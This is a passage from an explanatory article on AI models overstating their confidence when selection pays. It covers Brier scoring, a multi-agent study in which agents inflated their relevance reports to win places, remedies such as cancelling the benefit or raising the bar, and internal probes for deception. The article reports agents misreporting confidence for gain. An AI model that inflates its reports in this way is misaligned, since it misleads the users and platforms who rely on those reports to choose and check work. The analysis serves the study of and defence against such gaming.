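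A fairer test would use many questions and at least two neutral wordings. If the model's stated confidence rises much more when it stands to gain than it varies between the neutral wordings, the incentive is a likely cause. A model that inflates its confidence everywhere or recognises the test would still pass. And a sincere second opinion may still be a poor guide to whether code works, as the coding models' estimates of their own solutions showed.

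### Scoring rules that reward honesty

A developer or platform can change what the model gains, which a user usually cannot do. A proper scoring rule rewards confidence reports so that the model scores best on average by giving its true estimate. Under the Brier score, for example, any exaggeration raises the expected penalty by the square of its size.

If the report also decides who gets the job, honest reporting may no longer be an agent's best choice under the Brier rule. Suppose selection is worth 1 to an agent and the platform multiplies the Brier penalty by 25. Exaggerating by 20 points then adds 25 × 0.2² = 1 to the expected penalty, which equals the value of selection, and any smaller exaggeration adds less. If the platform accepts reports of at least 60%, an agent whose real chance is between 40% and 60% therefore gains by reporting 60%. A heavier penalty narrows this range but never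 removes it, because a small enough exaggeration always adds less to the penalty than selection is worth.

*Strategic Calibration in LLM Multi-Agent Systems* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports this effect in groups of six model agents that competed for two places by reporting how relevant their search results were. The agents were small and large models from the Qwen and DeepSeek families. Rewarding selection raised their average confidence by 0.218 compared with a neutral request, and 95.8% of eligible agents crossed the cut-off for selection. Adding a Brier score reduced the rise to 0.070, but 51.6% still crossed the cut-off.

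One remedy is to cancel the benefit of selection and then apply the score. In a separate test, a program calculated the expected payoff of every possible report, and the model chose which to give. 75.3% of agents crossed the cut-off with an ordinary Brier score, but about 2% did when the system also cancelled the benefit. The models may have crossed more often with the ordinary score than in the earlier test because the program showed them when exaggerating would increase their payoff. A more complex rule, which added a penalty for displacing other agents, cut crossings to 0.8%, but it reproduced the correct selection less often (85.5% of the time, compared with 92.5%).

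The platform can cancel the benefit only if it knows how large the benefit is. In a simulation where the platform misjudged the size by 5%, the simpler rule produced exactly the right selection only about 15% of the time, and the more complex rule 46.5%. A flat subscription might remove some of the incentive, since the provider would earn no extra fee from each task. But the provider could still gain from sounding reliable if that persuaded customers to renew.

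The scores also require someone to find the right answer, even for work the platform turned down. Zhou and colleagues suggest checking a random sample and giving each check more weight. If the platform checks one report in ten, each result counts ten times as much, so the average reward stays the same. But individual rewards vary much more, and with six agents, more than half the rounds have no check.

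Lovén and Tarkoma (2026), in *The Endogeneity of Miscalibration*, propose allowing for the exaggeration instead of trying to remove it. In the example with a penalty weight of 25, the platform could raise the bar from 60% to 80%. An agent with a real chance of exactly 60% would gain nothing by claiming 80%, and one with a lower chance would lose. Any agent with a higher chance would gain by clearing the bar, so the platform would select exactly the agents it wants, even though many of them would be overstating their confidence. In general, for the Brier score,

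bar = break-even chance + √(value of selection / penalty weight)

The formula works only if the result is no higher than 100%, and a weight of 4 would put the bar at 110%. It also doesn't restore the lost detail, because an agent with any chance from 60% to 80% could report 80%. The report would therefore be a poor guide to how carefully a user should check the work.

### Internal signals

Developers can also look inside a model instead of relying on its reports. *Wired for Overconfidence* (2026) traced inflated confidence reports to a small group of components that responded to the model's answer largely regardless of whether it was correct. Adjusting only the ten most important components greatly improved calibration. This suggests that much overconfidence is a built-in tendency, so an inflated report alone doesn't show that a model is pursuing a goal.

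For Qwen and GLM, Asad and colleagues found that the model's reported belief was a better sign of deception than a simpler internal measure, the average probability of the words in its response. They also trained a program to recognise deceptive responses from Qwen's internal activity. It had an AUC of 0.92 to 0.96, but they found no evidence that the signal was active while Qwen was writing its answer. The signal may therefore show that Qwen can recognise a deceptive answer afterwards, rather than that it was planning one.

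People who use a commercial model through a chat window usually can't make any of these measurements. The company that can make them may also be the one that earns the fee. An outside evaluator with access to the model's internal activity would be better placed to check, but even that evaluator might find no internal sign of doubt in a model trained to treat a false answer as true.
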